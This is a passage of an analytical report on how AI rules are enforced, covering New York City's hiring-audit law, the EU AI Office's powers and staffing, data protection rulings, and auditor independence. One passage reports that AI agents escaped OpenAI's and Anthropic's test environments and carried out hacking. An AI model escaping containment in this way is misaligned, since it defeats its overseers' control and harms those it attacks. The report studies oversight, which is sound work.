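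Those who did try to complain may not have got through. The New York State Comptroller audited the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded in December 2025 that enforcement was "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

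If the agency notices one violation in 17 and fines every violation it notices, the maximum fine of $1,500 a day has an expected cost of about $88 a day. This estimate is rough because the Comptroller's 17 cases are only potential violations, but it suggests that the fines set in the law are a poor measure of the threat employers faced.

Money only partly explains the poor result. The agency also hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The Comptroller found the problems without any special power over employers. Because New Yorkers elect the Comptroller and the mayor can't dismiss the officeholder, this is the clearest example in the AI record of an independent body doing useful work. DCWP has since agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

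The case is good evidence that a short list of duties isn't enough to secure compliance. Employers had only three duties to keep track of and hardly any principles to trade off against each other. But they had discretion over whether the law applied to them, a reason to hide bad results, and little fear of being caught. Cutting one of the duties would not fix any of these problems.

It is much weaker evidence that length is harmless, because no other city tried a longer version of the same law. The agency that enforces a short law may also have many other laws to enforce. DCWP (2025) licenses nearly 45,000 businesses in more than 40 industries and enforces consumer and workplace laws that cover many more. If a fixed enforcement budget causes dilution, the amount of dilution depends on everything the agency has to enforce, so a legislator could make it worse even by adding only short laws.

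Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). A discriminatory result can itself break that law, whereas New York City only requires employers to report it.

### What the EU can do to a developer

The EU has given its enforcer far stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, and order the companies to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts the limit for Google's parent company,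 Alphabet, at more than €9 billion. Under California's SB 53, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

The power to get evidence may matter even more. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for a model's weights and source code, and for all the access that the company's own employees have. The European Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, so that the company can't easily learn what they are looking for. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

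The AI Office, which uses these powers, is part of a Commission department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology. No developer controls it, so it counts as an independent enforcer in the sense used here. But it also promotes European AI, and its superiors have to consider trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. If a company offers commitments to deal with a serious risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and therefore enforceable.

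The European Commission's first big test in enforcing AI rules is the hacking by AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments this summer. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies and had fined nobody.

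The outcome may depend on what the law covers, as it did in New York. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, though lawyers have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. If it doesn't, the enforcer's powers to access the weights and impose a fine of billions won't help in this case.

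Four months without a fine doesn't mean enforcement has failed. Christoph compares the AI Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, whose duties for very large platforms began in August 2023. Within months, the Commission opened proceedings against X (formerly Twitter), but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that the investigations still made platforms take the law more seriously.

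### Data protection authorities

Data protection authorities have dealt with AI developers for longer, and European courts have now examined some of their decisions.

| Authority and company | What the authority did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, OpenAI | Temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023 | Within weeks OpenAI added a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age checks |
| Italy, OpenAI | Fined the company €15 million in 2024 | A court annulled the fine in March 2026 |
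| UK, Clearview AI | Fined the company £7.5 million in 2022 | The authority lost, then won on appeal in October 2025. Clearview got permission to appeal again |
| Ireland, Meta | Pressed it in 2024 not to train AI on users' public posts | Meta paused for nearly a year and resumed with more safeguards |
| Ireland, X | Asked a court in 2024 to stop it training its chatbot Grok on users' posts | X agreed to stop using the posts in question |

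The fines have fared poorly, and the disputes have mostly been about who had the authority to impose them. Under EU data protection law, the authority in the country where a company has its main European office normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no European office when Italy began investigating ChatGPT. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before Italy issued its fine. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the court held that Italy should have passed the case to Ireland by then, and it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

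The British case against Clearview, the face recognition company, has also depended on jurisdiction. A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO* notes that after the ICO's win, a lower tribunal would still have to hear Clearview's objections to the fine itself. The ICO updated its *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) three and a half years after the fine to record the company's latest permission to appeal.

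In the Italian ruling, the authority lost because the company had acquired a different lead regulator in the middle of the case, not because a government had sacked the authority's members or cut its budget. The usual idea of independence doesn't cover this problem. A developer that can choose where to put its European office has some influence over who enforces the law against it, however independent each authority may be.

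Orders to stop have worked better than fines. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) lists Italy's annulled fine as the only final decision by any European authority on the launch of ChatGPT, although authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also opened investigations. It still credits the authorities with real changes to products. There is no comparison group, but when a company adds age checks within weeks of a ban, the ban is the obvious explanation. A fine that comes years later and may be annulled gives a company much less reason to act.

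We can't tell how far a lack of staff explains why there are so few formal decisions. Christoph mentions that critics consider some of the EU's 27 national authorities under-resourced, but no study seems to have compared their staff with the number of AI cases they handle. The rule on main offices concentrates the work in Ireland. The Irish authority received the OpenAI files from other countries and opened an inquiry into Grok's training in 2025. In February 2026, it announced another inquiry into sexualised images that Grok created (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

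### Auditors whom the company pays

A regulator with few experts can rely on private auditors, as New York City did. Local Law 144 requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer still picks and pays the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the law's rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The software usually belongs to a vendor that the law doesn't cover, so even a determined auditor may not see its inner workings or training data.

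The best evidence that payment matters comes from an experiment on pollution audits that Esther Duflo and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat and published in 2013. Factories there normally hired their own environmental auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But it suggests that the disappointing results of outside certification in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme needn't apply to auditors whom the company doesn't choose.

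The EU's rules for evaluating AI models partly resemble the Indian design. The Commission, rather than the developer, appoints the outside experts, though the developer can object to an expert. The Commission has to consider whether the experts share owners, managers or staff with a developer, or have had a contract with one in the previous 12 months.

Developers still pick most of their own outside testers. Anthropic's evaluators have access much like an employee's, far more than New York's auditors usually get, but they have it because Anthropic invited them. An evaluator in that position can find problems that no regulator would, but may also worry that the invitation won't last.

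New York State will soon have its own public body to assess AI developers. The state's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and sets safety and reporting rules for frontier developers with revenue of at least $500 million, according to a guide by the compliance company GLACIS. Governor Kathy Hochul announced at the signing that an office in the state's Department of Financial Services would assess large developers and report every year. Like the EU's AI Office, it will be part of a government department, so it will be exposed to politics. The annual report should at least make it harder for the office to neglect its job unnoticed for two years, as the city's agency did.

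### Capture, politics and paperwork

In New York City, industry seems to have had its main influence before enforcement began, rather than through the regulatory capture that sceptics expect. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that lobbying shaped the law's definition of the tools it covers. This definition lets employers exempt themselves. The agency's own failings, such as lost phone calls and an unused workbook, look more like neglect than favours to employers.

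The AI Office is harder to judge. It has promised more trust to companies that sign its voluntary code of practice, and regular private talks could make the office too friendly with them, but the talks could also fix problems faster than a lawsuit would. A good test will be whether the talks lead to binding commitments or only vague assurances.

The Commission is clearly under political pressure. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The Commission announced the fine despite earlier American criticism, so the pressure hasn't stopped enforcement altogether. It might still affect which cases the Commission opens and how quickly, which outsiders would struggle to detect.

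The worry about paper compliance has the most support. An employer in New York City can satisfy the law with an audit that leaves out much of the data, and the agency that reviewed those audits missed most of the apparent faults. Enforcers can reduce this problem by examining the system instead of its documentation. The EU has the power to do this, but the work takes people with the right skills.

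### More duties than staff?

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on the safety of advanced models. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Office has also had trouble finding skilled people. At one point it had more than 125 staff but no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

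The Office's staff has grown along with its duties, though. In early 2025 the German MEP Axel Voss counted about 85 people, about 30 of them implementing the AI Act. The compliance and safety units together now have 72. The two counts may not cover the same jobs, but they don't suggest that the Office took on new duties with a fixed staff.

That could change, because the Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which would raise the total from 72 to 110 if they all went to these two units. The workload could then grow by about 53% without reducing the staff time for each task. The Commission's proposed amendments of November 2025 would also make the Office responsible for many AI systems built on general-purpose models, including those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Nobody seems to have estimated how much work this would add.

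No study has measured whether enforcement per duty has fallen at any of these bodies. New York City would be a good place to look, because DCWP enforced many consumer and workplace laws before it took on hiring algorithms. Researchers could compare its inspections under those older laws before and after July 2023. They might not find much of a drop, because reviewing 32 companies' audits in two years can't have taken many inspectors away from other work. The new duty was probably neglected most, whereas dilution would mainly weaken enforcement of the older laws.
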